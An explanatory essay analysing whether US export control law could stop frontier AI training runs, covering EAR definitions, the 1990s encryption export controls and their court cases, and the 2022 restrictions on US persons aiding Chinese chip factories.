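# Export control law as a means of halting frontier AI training in the United States

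## How US export control law works

Export control law determines which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and which foreigners may receive them. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes the rules for most commercial items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes those rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and grants or refuses licenses. Since October 2022, BIS has extended the regulations in stages to advanced computing chips. The aim is to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI models, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

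Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day. Producing one takes a training run, a computation on many thousands of chips that adjusts the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that, together with the model's architecture, make a working copy. The EAR do not prohibit training runs in the United States. Whether export law could still stop one depends on which acts the law regulates and how quickly BIS can require a license for them.

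### What the law covers

Congress passed ECRA as part of the annual defense authorization act, which the President signed on August 13, 2018. The same act repealed most of the Export Administration Act of 1979, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Congress directed the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, along with certain activities of US persons that support weapons programs or foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security began to carry out the provision on foreign military intelligence in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021).

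Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the EAR cover any item that warrants control and that no other agency controls exclusively, including purely civilian items. Lawyers often describe the EAR more narrowly, as rules on dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "item" broadly, as commodities, software and technology.

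*Part 734* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines which items are "subject to the EAR". They include everything in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. Foreign-made goods are also covered if they contain enough controlled US content: more than 25 percent of their value for most destinations, more than 10 percent for a few heavily restricted countries, and any amount for some sensitive goods. The foreign direct product rules add certain foreign goods that are the direct product of US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on it. One of these rules covers advanced AI chips made in Taiwan. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept that rule's worldwide scope when it revised the chip controls in November 2026.

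Every chip in an American lab's racks and nearly every unpublished file on its disks is already under BIS's jurisdiction, but that status alone does not oblige the lab to do anything. BIS warns in Part 734 that being subject to the EAR does not mean that a license requirement applies. The requirement must come from another provision, and it applies to a particular act.

### Technology, source code and object code

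For physical goods the regulated thing is easy to identify. Software and knowledge need definitions, because BIS treats their different forms differently.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines source code as a convenient expression of one or more processes that a programming system can turn into a form that equipment can execute, and object code as the resulting executable form. The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* explains that a programmer writes source code in a text editor, and a compiler turns it into a file of machine-readable instructions. Technology is a separate category, defined as information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item, among other activities. It can take any form, from a blueprint to a conversation.

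At an AI lab, the scripts that set up a training run are source code, and the compiled programs that the chips execute are object code. An engineer's account of why the last run failed and how to fix it would count as technology.

Weights do not fit any of these definitions well, because nobody writes them, no compiler produces them, and they do nothing until other software loads them. In January 2025 BIS added entry 4E091, which covered the weights of the largest closed models, to the technology entries on its control list, and it removed the entry in November 2026. Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are classified as EAR99, and closed weights now appear to be EAR99 unless another entry describes them.

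### The regulated acts

BIS introduced most of the current definitions of terms such as "export", "release" and "foreign person" in a June 2016 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016). The definitions are now in Part 734.

An export includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States, whether by sending a crate by ship or emailing a file. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, such as when a data center in Malaysia hands its servers to a new operator.

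A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The definition expressly excludes object code. A foreign person is any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee or asylee. The term also covers companies and other bodies not organized under US law. Release means letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or exchanging either with that person in speech or writing. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as typical occasions for release.

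The law then treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who grew up in China and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The State Department's separate rules for military items are stricter. Under those rules, Boston College explains, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

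The University of Pittsburgh tells its researchers that a foreign person in the United States needs no export license to operate controlled equipment, but may need one to receive the technology or source code behind it. This gives labs with foreign staff considerable latitude, because a foreign engineer may submit jobs to a cluster of controlled chips as long as the access includes no controlled technology or source code.

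BIS also lists activities that are not exports, reexports or transfers. These include shipping goods from one state to another and sending software or technology from one person in the United States to another who is not a foreign person. The EAR glossary defines "transfer" on its own more broadly, to include shipments and releases within the United States. But the license requirements for AI chips apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so they do not cover a sale between two American companies in Texas.

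### Where a license requirement comes from

To find out whether a regulated act needs a license, an exporter works through five questions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019): what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. For the first two, the exporter consults the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and gives the reasons for control, and checks those reasons against the destination. Advanced AI chips, for example, have the number 3A090. Since November 19, 2026, they have needed a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as well as for a longer list of countries that includes China. In the five added countries, the requirement excludes qualifying customers headquartered in the United States. BIS can also list a new technology provisionally while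 it decides on a lasting classification.

An end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with an item, and it applies regardless of the list or in addition to it. Under one such control in the same November rule, as Morrison Foerster describe, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

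BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. The regulations have long allowed the agency to inform an exporter that a license is required, which is why the document is called an "is-informed letter". The 2001 text, from when the agency was called the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), allowed it to do so "either individually by specific notice or through amendment to the EAR". Under the passage on nuclear uses, the agency could do this if there was an unacceptable risk that the items would end up in a prohibited activity. By 2008 the sections on missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and the activities of US persons had corresponding paragraphs, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) made their wording more consistent.

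A more recent version, in Part 734, covers foreign-made items and requires little paperwork. Either of two officials, a principal deputy assistant secretary or a deputy assistant secretary, may give the notice or direct someone else to give it. They may do so orally, but a signed written notice must follow within two working days.

A letter of this kind is the most convenient instrument in the EAR for a government that needs to act quickly, because BIS need not amend the list and the letter binds its addressee at once. Its scope is limited, however. The 2001 wording refers to the export or reexport of specified items to specified end users. Leaving aside the separate power over US persons, the letter can impose a license requirement on an export that did not previously need a license, but it cannot make an activity an export if it is not one already.

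### Exemption from ordinary rulemaking

The Administrative Procedure Act is the general statute on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. Ordinarily, an agency must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect, and a company harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary.

Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements of administrative procedure. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) are not subject to sections 551, 553 through 559, or 701 through 706 of title 5. Section 553 requires agencies to take public comments, sections 554 through 557 govern formal hearings, and sections 701 through 706 provide for judicial review. The exceptions concern penalty proceedings.

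The 1979 act had the same exemption, but in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress also stated its intent that new controls should, to the extent practicable, first be issued as proposals with a meaningful opportunity for comment. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Administrative Procedure*, the corresponding section of ECRA instead requires the President to notify congressional committees in advance.

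The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the exemption for its November 2026 chip rule, which it announced on November 15 in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, two months before the public comment period closes on January 19, 2027. BIS could, in principle, regulate an American AI lab the same way. The lab could still argue in court that the agency had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it could not make the usual complaint that officials acted arbitrarily or skipped a required step.

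### Published material and fundamental research

The EAR generally do not cover unclassified technology and software that have been "published", which Part 734 defines as being available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting them on an open website qualifies, as does submitting a manuscript or dataset to a journal or open conference if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. BIS still controls some published material, namely certain encryption software and computer files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm.

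The other exclusion covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A university group that plans to release its code can include students of any nationality without asking whether each conversation about its results is an export. The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that others give the group for the research.

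Frontier labs benefit little from the EAR's exclusion for research intended for publication, because they keep their best training methods and weights secret for commercial reasons. BIS states in a note that results become subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary.

The exclusions also give labs an incentive to publish their model weights, which could undermine efforts to restrain a dangerous model through export controls. BIS has jurisdiction over weights that a lab keeps private, but loses it if the lab posts them for anyone to download. Under current rules, BIS could not then require a license for further copies.

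### A lab in Texas

The table marks which steps are regulated acts for a hypothetical lab in Texas. The lab buys chips made in Taiwan, trains a model with American and foreign staff, stores the weights and serves users in the US and abroad. It publishes neither its code nor its weights. A "yes" means that BIS could require a license for the step, not that the step needs one.

| Step | Regulated act? | Why |
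|---|---|---|
| Chips go from Taiwan to Malaysia for packaging | Yes, a reexport | They move between two foreign countries |
| Finished chips go from Taiwan to Texas | No | The United States is not a foreign country, so this is no reexport |
| American engineers share source code in the office | No | No foreign person receives it |
| An engineer on a work visa reads the source code | Yes, a deemed export | A foreign person receives source code |
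| The same engineer submits jobs to the cluster | No | Operating equipment reveals no technology or source code |
| The chips carry out the training run | No | Nothing leaves the country and nobody receives anything |
| The lab stores the weights in Texas | No | They stay where they are |
| The lab copies the weights to a server abroad | Yes, an export | They leave the country |
| Users in the United States query the model | No, in the ordinary case | They receive answers, and no weights or source code |
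| Users abroad query the model | Disputed | Answers cross the border while the weights stay |

The chips can be subject to the EAR even when moving them is not a regulated act. They are subject to it in Taiwan because of the foreign direct product rule, and in Texas because everything in the United States is. But shipping them from Taiwan to Texas is not an export, reexport or in-country transfer as the EAR defines those terms. BIS can regulate the earlier stages, when chips move from one foreign country to another or change hands within Taiwan, and any later attempt to send them out of the United States.

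A deemed export to an engineer on a visa takes place when the engineer first opens the lab's code, perhaps months before the training run begins. The lab needs a license only if a list entry, an end-use control or a letter from BIS requires one for that code and the engineer's country. A colleague with a green card can read the same code without a license.

Sending or storing unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption protects it to federal standards, no third party receives the means of decryption, and the lab does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. An encrypted backup of model weights in Ireland can meet these conditions. Weights that servers in Ireland load to answer users less clearly meet them, because the servers have to decrypt the weights first.

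A training run in a Texas data center changes model weights stored in Texas. Creating a new item is not exporting it, even if the item becomes subject to the EAR as soon as it exists. Regulated acts may well accompany the run. Foreign engineers may study the code while it executes, and a lab that splits a run between data centers in two countries exports data whenever the American site sends updated weights to the foreign one. But the lab can avoid these acts without stopping the computation, by reassigning the engineers or keeping all the machines in the United States.

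BIS could rewrite the definitions to some extent. The agency notes in Part 734 that the chapter sets out how far it has used its legal authority so far, not the limits of that authority. The exemption from ordinary rulemaking would let it act within days. But a new definition would still need a basis in ECRA, which covers exports, reexports, in-country transfers and specific activities of US persons. If a rule called a computation in Texas an export, with no foreign recipient and nothing leaving the country, it would invite a challenge that the agency had exceeded its statutory authority, and the exemption does not prevent such challenges.

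Export law can therefore halt a training run only by acting on something the run depends on. BIS could bar foreign engineers from the code they work on, which would most affect labs that rely heavily on them. It could interfere with the supply of chips before they reach Texas. It could restrict foreign access to the finished model, reducing the revenue that pays for the next one. It could also use penalties. Part 734 extends the EAR to any activity prohibited by an order issued under those regulations. These orders include denial orders, which BIS uses to suspend a company's export privileges.

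## The encryption controls of the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can easily read it. Throughout the 1990s, Americans could write, sell and use such software at home, however strong it was, but they often needed the government's permission to export it. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, nevertheless call the export rules "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of encryption inside the United States as well as abroad. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Susan Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in freer exports, and they wrote as critics of the policy. If they are right, the encryption controls are a close precedent for using export law to change what American technology companies do at home.

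### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s, cryptography belonged almost entirely to governments and their armed forces. Then IBM developed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on research and publication, but a committee of the American Council on Education recommended only that authors submit their papers to the NSA voluntarily. According to Diffie and Landau, officials soon realized that they could still control the deployment of encryption even if they could not control research.

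The NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, explained the purpose of the controls in a statement to a federal court, which Judge Charles Richey quoted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Crowell wrote that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to deny the government information vital to national security. The number of encrypted messages mattered as well as the strength of the encryption. Diffie and Landau explain that an intelligence agency has a fraction of a second to sort each message it intercepts. An encrypted message stands out as worth recording while few people encrypt, but once many people do, even weak encryption fills the agency's disks with messages it cannot sort. The controls could therefore help the NSA even though foreign experts already knew how to build strong ciphers.

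At first, the State Department ran the controls under the Arms Export Control Act. It placed encryption software on the US Munitions List, which also covers tanks and body armor. An exporter needed an individual license that named the product and the customer. Getting one took weeks or months, and a company that sold through resellers often did not know who its customers were. The department could refuse a license even if the buyer could easily get equivalent software elsewhere.

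On November 15, 1996, President Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) moved control over nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department. In a memorandum that month, printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Clinton maintained that national security still required export controls but acknowledged encryption's growing civilian use and the market's economic importance. An interim rule published in the Federal Register (1996) on December 30 brought encryption under the EAR. The rule changed little at first. Diffie and Landau report that the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce along with the task, and government lawyers later wrote in a brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, that the new rules kept largely the same licensing policy.

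The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, treated encryption software more strictly than other software. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, lists the differences. The agency defined "export" to include posting encryption software on the internet, unless the person who posted it took adequate precautions against transfer abroad. It also denied encryption software the usual exclusions for published software, the results of fundamental research and foreign products with little US content. Printed source code remained exempt, although the agency reserved the right to restrict pages that could easily be scanned into a computer.

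The agency has already withdrawn the exclusion for published material from a whole class of software by regulation, without a new statute. It might try to do the same for published model weights.

### Key lengths and key recovery

For a well-designed cipher, the length of the key determines how hard it is to read a message without permission, because each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer in 1992 could try them all in about a month. That year, the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on streamlined export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. The table shows how the limit later rose, according to Diffie and Landau.

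| From | What companies could export with relative ease | Possible keys, compared with 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Products using two approved RSA algorithms, with keys of up to 40 bits | Same |
| 1997 | Products using DES, with 56-bit keys, if the maker promised to develop key recovery | About 65,000 times as many |
| September 1998 | Products with keys of up to 56 bits | About 65,000 times as many |
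| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after a one-time review | No fixed limit |

Key recovery lets someone other than the user, such as a government agency with a court order, obtain the key. The Clinton administration first promoted the idea in 1993 with Clipper, an 80-bit system in which federal agencies would hold the keys in two parts. Few people bought it. In the fall of 1996 the administration tried again through export licensing. During 1997 and 1998, a company could export DES products quite freely if it signed a memorandum promising to build key recovery into its future systems.

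The offer is a clear case of the government using export controls to influence product design. Requiring American companies to give the government access to their customers' keys would have taken a new act of Congress, but Commerce could offer easier access to foreign markets in return for a promise. BIS might likewise grant an AI lab a license it badly wants if the lab agrees to change how it develops its models. But the encryption offer failed commercially. The administration dropped the condition for 56-bit products before the two years were up, and by then customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys.

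Pressure to loosen the controls further came from several sources. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a study by a panel of sixteen experts, thirteen of whom had security clearances. The panel concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the drawbacks, and that export policy was hampering the use of strong encryption within the United States. Members of Congress introduced bills to relax the controls, and in 1999 one passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with adequate security instead of paying for custom products. European governments, alarmed by reports that US intelligence was intercepting commercial communications, began to diverge from American policy.

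On September 16, 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would loosen its controls on encryption exports. Under the rules of January 14, 2000, a company could export a retail encryption product after submitting it for review, unless the government objected or asked for more time within thirty days. The government kept tighter controls on sales to foreign governments and on products for protecting large communications networks. Anyone could post open-source encryption code after notifying the government. In July 2000, after the European Union had liberalized its own encryption trade, the administration ended licensing requirements for exports to the EU's fifteen members and several other allies.

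The administration changed the regulations itself, so the executive branch kept the power to tighten them again, which an act of Congress would have taken away.

### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. In June 1991 someone posted it to Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors in San Jose began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. The program counted as a munition, so exporting it without a license was a felony, and Zimmermann faced a possible 51 months in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. Zimmermann said other people had put the program on the internet.

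Phil Dubois, Zimmermann's lawyer, wrote in *Dubois' correspondence* that he did not expect the government to prosecute anyone just for developing PGP. Prosecutors would have to prove that Zimmermann had exported the program or conspired to do so, and Dubois thought even this theory was unprecedented. They would have had to treat an upload inside the United States as an export because foreigners could then download the file.

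In January 1996 the US Attorney, Michael Yamaguchi, declined to prosecute Zimmermann and gave no reason. William Keane, the prosecutor who oversaw the case, told the *Wall Street Journal* that people should not conclude that the internet was "now free for export", according to a mailing list post by McCullagh (1996), *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*. Diffie and Landau suspect that the decision was influenced by MIT Press's publication of PGP's source code as a book. The book used a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government had not tried to stop its publication.

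No court therefore ruled on whether Zimmermann had exported anything. Less than a year later, the Commerce Department settled the question for encryption software by adding internet posting to its definition of "export". An agency can thus extend a control to conduct inside the country by redefining a term, provided that the conduct has some connection with foreigners, as uploading a file that anyone abroad can download obviously does.

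### Karn and the exportable book

Three other Americans took the government to court. In February 1994, Philip Karn, a network engineer, asked the State Department whether its controls covered Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which includes printed source code for several strong ciphers. The department said it had no jurisdiction over the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department said the disk was a munition. After two unsuccessful appeals within the department, Karn sued in September 1995.

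In March 1996 Judge Richey ruled for the government on every claim. Karn had argued that treating the disk differently from the book was arbitrary, but Richey found that the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing what the State Department designated as a munition. The statute did not bar constitutional claims, so Richey also considered Karn's free speech claim under the First Amendment.

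Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the source code together with its explanatory comments. He added in a footnote that source code without comments is "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function". Because the government wanted to control the disk over what foreign intelligence targets could do with the code, and not over any idea the code expressed, he applied a fairly lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about burning draft cards. Under that test, a restriction is valid if it is within the government's power, furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and limits speech no more than that interest requires.

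Karn objected that foreigners could already get the same code from the book or the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which the court would not examine. Richey also considered it rational to control the disk but not the book, because typing or scanning the printed code takes time and effort.

An AI company might argue, much as Karn did, that restricting its model is pointless when foreign users can get a comparable one elsewhere. A judge who followed Richey would not weigh evidence of foreign availability. But Richey's opinion carries limited authority. In January 1997 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back because Clinton had moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Karn applied again under the new rules, Commerce refused, and he amended his complaint. After the January 2000 rules effectively freed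 his code for export, he let the court dismiss the case as moot, as he recounts in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000).

### Bernstein and the withdrawn opinion

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a mathematical paper, in source code and in English instructions, and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish them. The department said he needed one for all three. It exempted the paper only after Bernstein sued in February 1995.

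Bernstein's code, Snuffle, filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything on its own because it lacked a hash function, which turns an input into a short and usually fixed-length output. Bernstein had noticed that the government controlled encryption programs but not hash functions, and he wrote Snuffle partly to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into an encryption program.

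Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. In December she held that the munitions rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. The Commerce Department took over encryption controls that same month, so Bernstein challenged its rules too. In August 1997 Patel found them unconstitutional because they treated encryption software worse than other software. She barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but suspended that order pending appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

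A panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld Patel's ruling two to one in May 1999. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a machine. Fletcher, writing for the majority, answered that a computer cannot run source code until a compiler has translated it, and that programmers also write it for other people to read. Cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. She also rejected the broader claim that speech loses its protection once it has a practical function. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not give the government the power to license speech.

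After finding that the rules restricted expression, Fletcher considered the licensing procedure. The Supreme Court had held in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship, that a licensing system for speech must decide within a short, fixed time and allow prompt court review. The encryption rules gave officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but set no limit on how long the President could take. Applicants could not challenge the final decision in court. The only standard officials had to apply was consistency with national security and foreign policy.

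ECRA exempts export controls from ordinary judicial review, which helps protect BIS from a challenge by a chip maker. Under Fletcher's reasoning, that exemption would count against the government if the controlled item was protected speech, so it might weaken BIS's position against someone who wants to publish code.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, writing that most people who export encryption code want to give others a tool for keeping messages secret, and that very few recipients care about any idea in it. He would have treated the export of source code as conduct and rejected Bernstein's challenge to the rules as a whole, but left him free to argue that they were unconstitutional in his own case. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take up the question.

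Fletcher kept the ruling narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she expressed no opinion on object code. She also noted that the government had not tried to prove that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security. The Supreme Court has suggested that such proof might make a prior restraint lawful.

The decision never took effect. The Departments of Commerce and Justice announced that the controls remained fully in force while they considered an appeal. On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges. Before the rehearing took place, Commerce issued the January 2000 rules, and the appeals court returned the case to Patel.

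Bernstein continued the suit, arguing that the new rules were too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, Justice Department attorney Tony Coppolino told Patel that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules, and that researchers at a conference would not have to email the agency every time they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on these assurances and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional, according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003). She left Bernstein free to return to court if the government threatened to enforce the rules against him.

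### Junger and the surviving precedent

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify five programs, and it found that four needed an export license. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code without a license, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained controlled code.

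Junger sued and lost in the district court, which held that encryption source code was more functional than expressive. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming".

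The ruling did not give Junger the right to post his programs. Martin wrote that courts should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech. But the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it directly. It was unclear from the evidence whether the government could show this, and the rules had since changed, so Martin sent the case back to the district court. Junger then settled rather than risk the victory, according to his statement in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*.

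Of the three, *Junger* is the only appellate ruling on code as speech that still stands. It binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and judges elsewhere may follow it but need not. The Congressional Research Service (2001) observed that the outcome of such cases generally depended on whether the court saw the encryption item and its export as essentially expressive or functional.

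None of the lawsuits produced a lasting decision on whether the encryption controls were constitutional. The government loosened its rules before a higher court could finally rule, and Diffie and Landau believe it was relieved to avoid the Supreme Court. BIS could still defend a new control on software in most appeals courts without facing a binding precedent against it. A company that sued would also have to expect the agency to amend the rule if it was losing, which might end the lawsuit.

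### Weaker products at home

The controls had their greatest effect on companies that wanted to sell encryption, rather than on those who, like the plaintiffs, wanted to publish it. Diffie and Landau explain why a company would weaken a product that it could lawfully sell at full strength in the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. Encryption was difficult to add to a finished system and usually had to be part of the original design. A company could make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, but then it had to maintain both and make them work together. The stronger version also made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was worse.

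Some companies made separate domestic and export editions of their software. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a US edition with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by the 40-bit version in about eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Many Americans also used the 40-bit edition because it was easier to obtain. In 1996 Lotus adopted a compromise for the international edition of Lotus Notes, an email and office program. This edition used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, in a form that only the NSA could read. The agency then had to search for only the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to search for all 64. The North American edition also used 64-bit keys but did not give the NSA any of the bits.

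These two examples qualify the claim that export controls weakened encryption at home. Netscape and Lotus each kept making a stronger edition for American customers, and no official stopped them. Diffie and Landau concede that companies would have paid for separate versions if domestic demand for security had been great enough. The controls weakened encryption at home because most buyers cared little about it and companies had little reason to spend money on it.

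Companies could also move the work abroad. In 1999 RSA Data Security opened a subsidiary in Australia to develop and sell strong encryption there. Open-source software made the controls even easier to evade. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it to the source code themselves.

Software still supported the weak ciphers long after the rules ended. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack on the encrypted connections between web browsers and websites. Many web servers still accepted the 512-bit RSA keys that the 1990s rules had allowed for export. RSA, a public-key system, needs much longer keys than a cipher like DES for the same security. By 2015 an attacker could break a 512-bit RSA key within hours on rented computers. By interfering with the start of a connection, the attacker could make a vulnerable browser and server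 use such a key even though both supported stronger ones. Two months later researchers described Logjam, which exploited export-grade keys in another public-key method, Diffie–Hellman. Both attacks affected American users and websites, although companies had had no reason to support the weak ciphers for fifteen years.

The same commercial pressure would not stop an AI lab from training frontier models, although the lab would have less revenue to pay for it. For most software companies in the 1990s, encryption was a minor feature that they could weaken without losing many customers, whereas a frontier lab sells the capability of its model. If BIS prohibited exports above some level of capability, the lab would have a strong reason to keep the better model for American customers and offer a weaker one abroad, as Netscape did with its browser.

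Netscape had to keep its browser with strong encryption from leaving the country, which it could attempt by asking for an American address. A rule that covers foreign nationals inside the United States would require a lab to know every user's citizenship or immigration status, which is much harder. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* reports that when the government imposed such a rule on Anthropic in June 2026, the company disabled two models for all its customers.

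### Source code and model weights

Model weights, like encryption software, are hard to control because they are digital files that anyone can easily copy and send abroad without going through customs. Once a lab posts its weights publicly, a later export control will achieve little. The United States treated Karn's disk as a munition even though the same code, and more, was available on foreign websites.

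Encryption programs and frontier models are much less alike in what it takes to make them. Bernstein could write Snuffle alone, and anyone with an ordinary computer could write and run a strong encryption program. Few companies can obtain enough chips to train a frontier model. When the United States withheld strong encryption, foreign programmers wrote their own. If a government withholds a frontier model, fewer developers abroad can build a replacement, and controls on chips can slow those who try. Export law therefore has more force over AI than it had over encryption, though mainly over AI developers abroad.

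The speech cases would also help a frontier lab less than they helped Bernstein and Junger, who wanted to publish and teach. A lab that keeps its weights secret cannot easily argue that a license requirement stops it from publishing them. Diffie and Landau describe a widely accepted convention that the First Amendment does not protect information that circulates narrowly enough. Officials treat an aircraft's maintenance manual, for example, more like a part of the aircraft than a publication, and they treated companies' private source code the same way. Diffie and Landau add that no court had thoroughly tested the government's claim to control the export of information.

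Even a lab that wanted to publish its weights would struggle to use Fletcher's argument, which depends on people writing source code for others to read. Nobody writes weights that way, and no engineer can read them as an account of how the model works. That makes them closer to object code, on which Fletcher expressed no opinion. The lab could cite Martin's comparison to a musical score and argue that researchers learn from weights by studying them with the right tools. A court might accept that and still uphold the control, since Martin allowed national security to outweigh protected speech.

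Engineers write the scripts that set up a training run, and their colleagues read them. If BIS required a license before a foreign engineer in California could see such a script, the lab could therefore cite *Junger* directly. Fletcher also wrote that the encryption rules burdened speech inside the country, because they covered communication with foreign nationals there. The lab's secrecy would still weaken its First Amendment claim.

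The First Amendment might therefore be a weaker obstacle to a control on closed weights than it was to the encryption rules, but removing that obstacle would not give BIS power over training. The export rules did not prohibit Karn, Bernstein and Junger from running their programs on their own computers while their lawsuits were pending. If the government had won all three cases outright, it could have kept requiring licenses to send encryption code abroad or post it online, but Americans could still have run the code at home.

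## The 2022 ban on Americans helping Chinese chip factories

The encryption controls applied to software that crossed a border or reached a foreigner. Another part of export law applies to the work of US persons, even if they ship nothing and reveal no American technology. In October 2022 BIS used this power against Americans who supplied or serviced equipment for China's most advanced chip factories, and within days several companies were withdrawing staff. A training run is also work, done by people and companies inside the United States, so this power might seem a more promising way to stop one than a control on shipments.

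### The power over US persons

ECRA gives the President authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, that authority also covers "the activities of United States persons, wherever located" relating to specific subjects: nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for making the precursors of chemical weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". Congress added the word "security" in December 2022. The list has no catch-all for other threats and does not mention computing or AI.

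For the weapons and nuclear subjects, the U.S. Code requires a US person to get a license for "other activities that may support the design, development, production" or use of the listed items. The Secretary of Commerce may tell someone individually that an activity needs a license, and must refuse the license if the activity would make a material contribution to one of those items.

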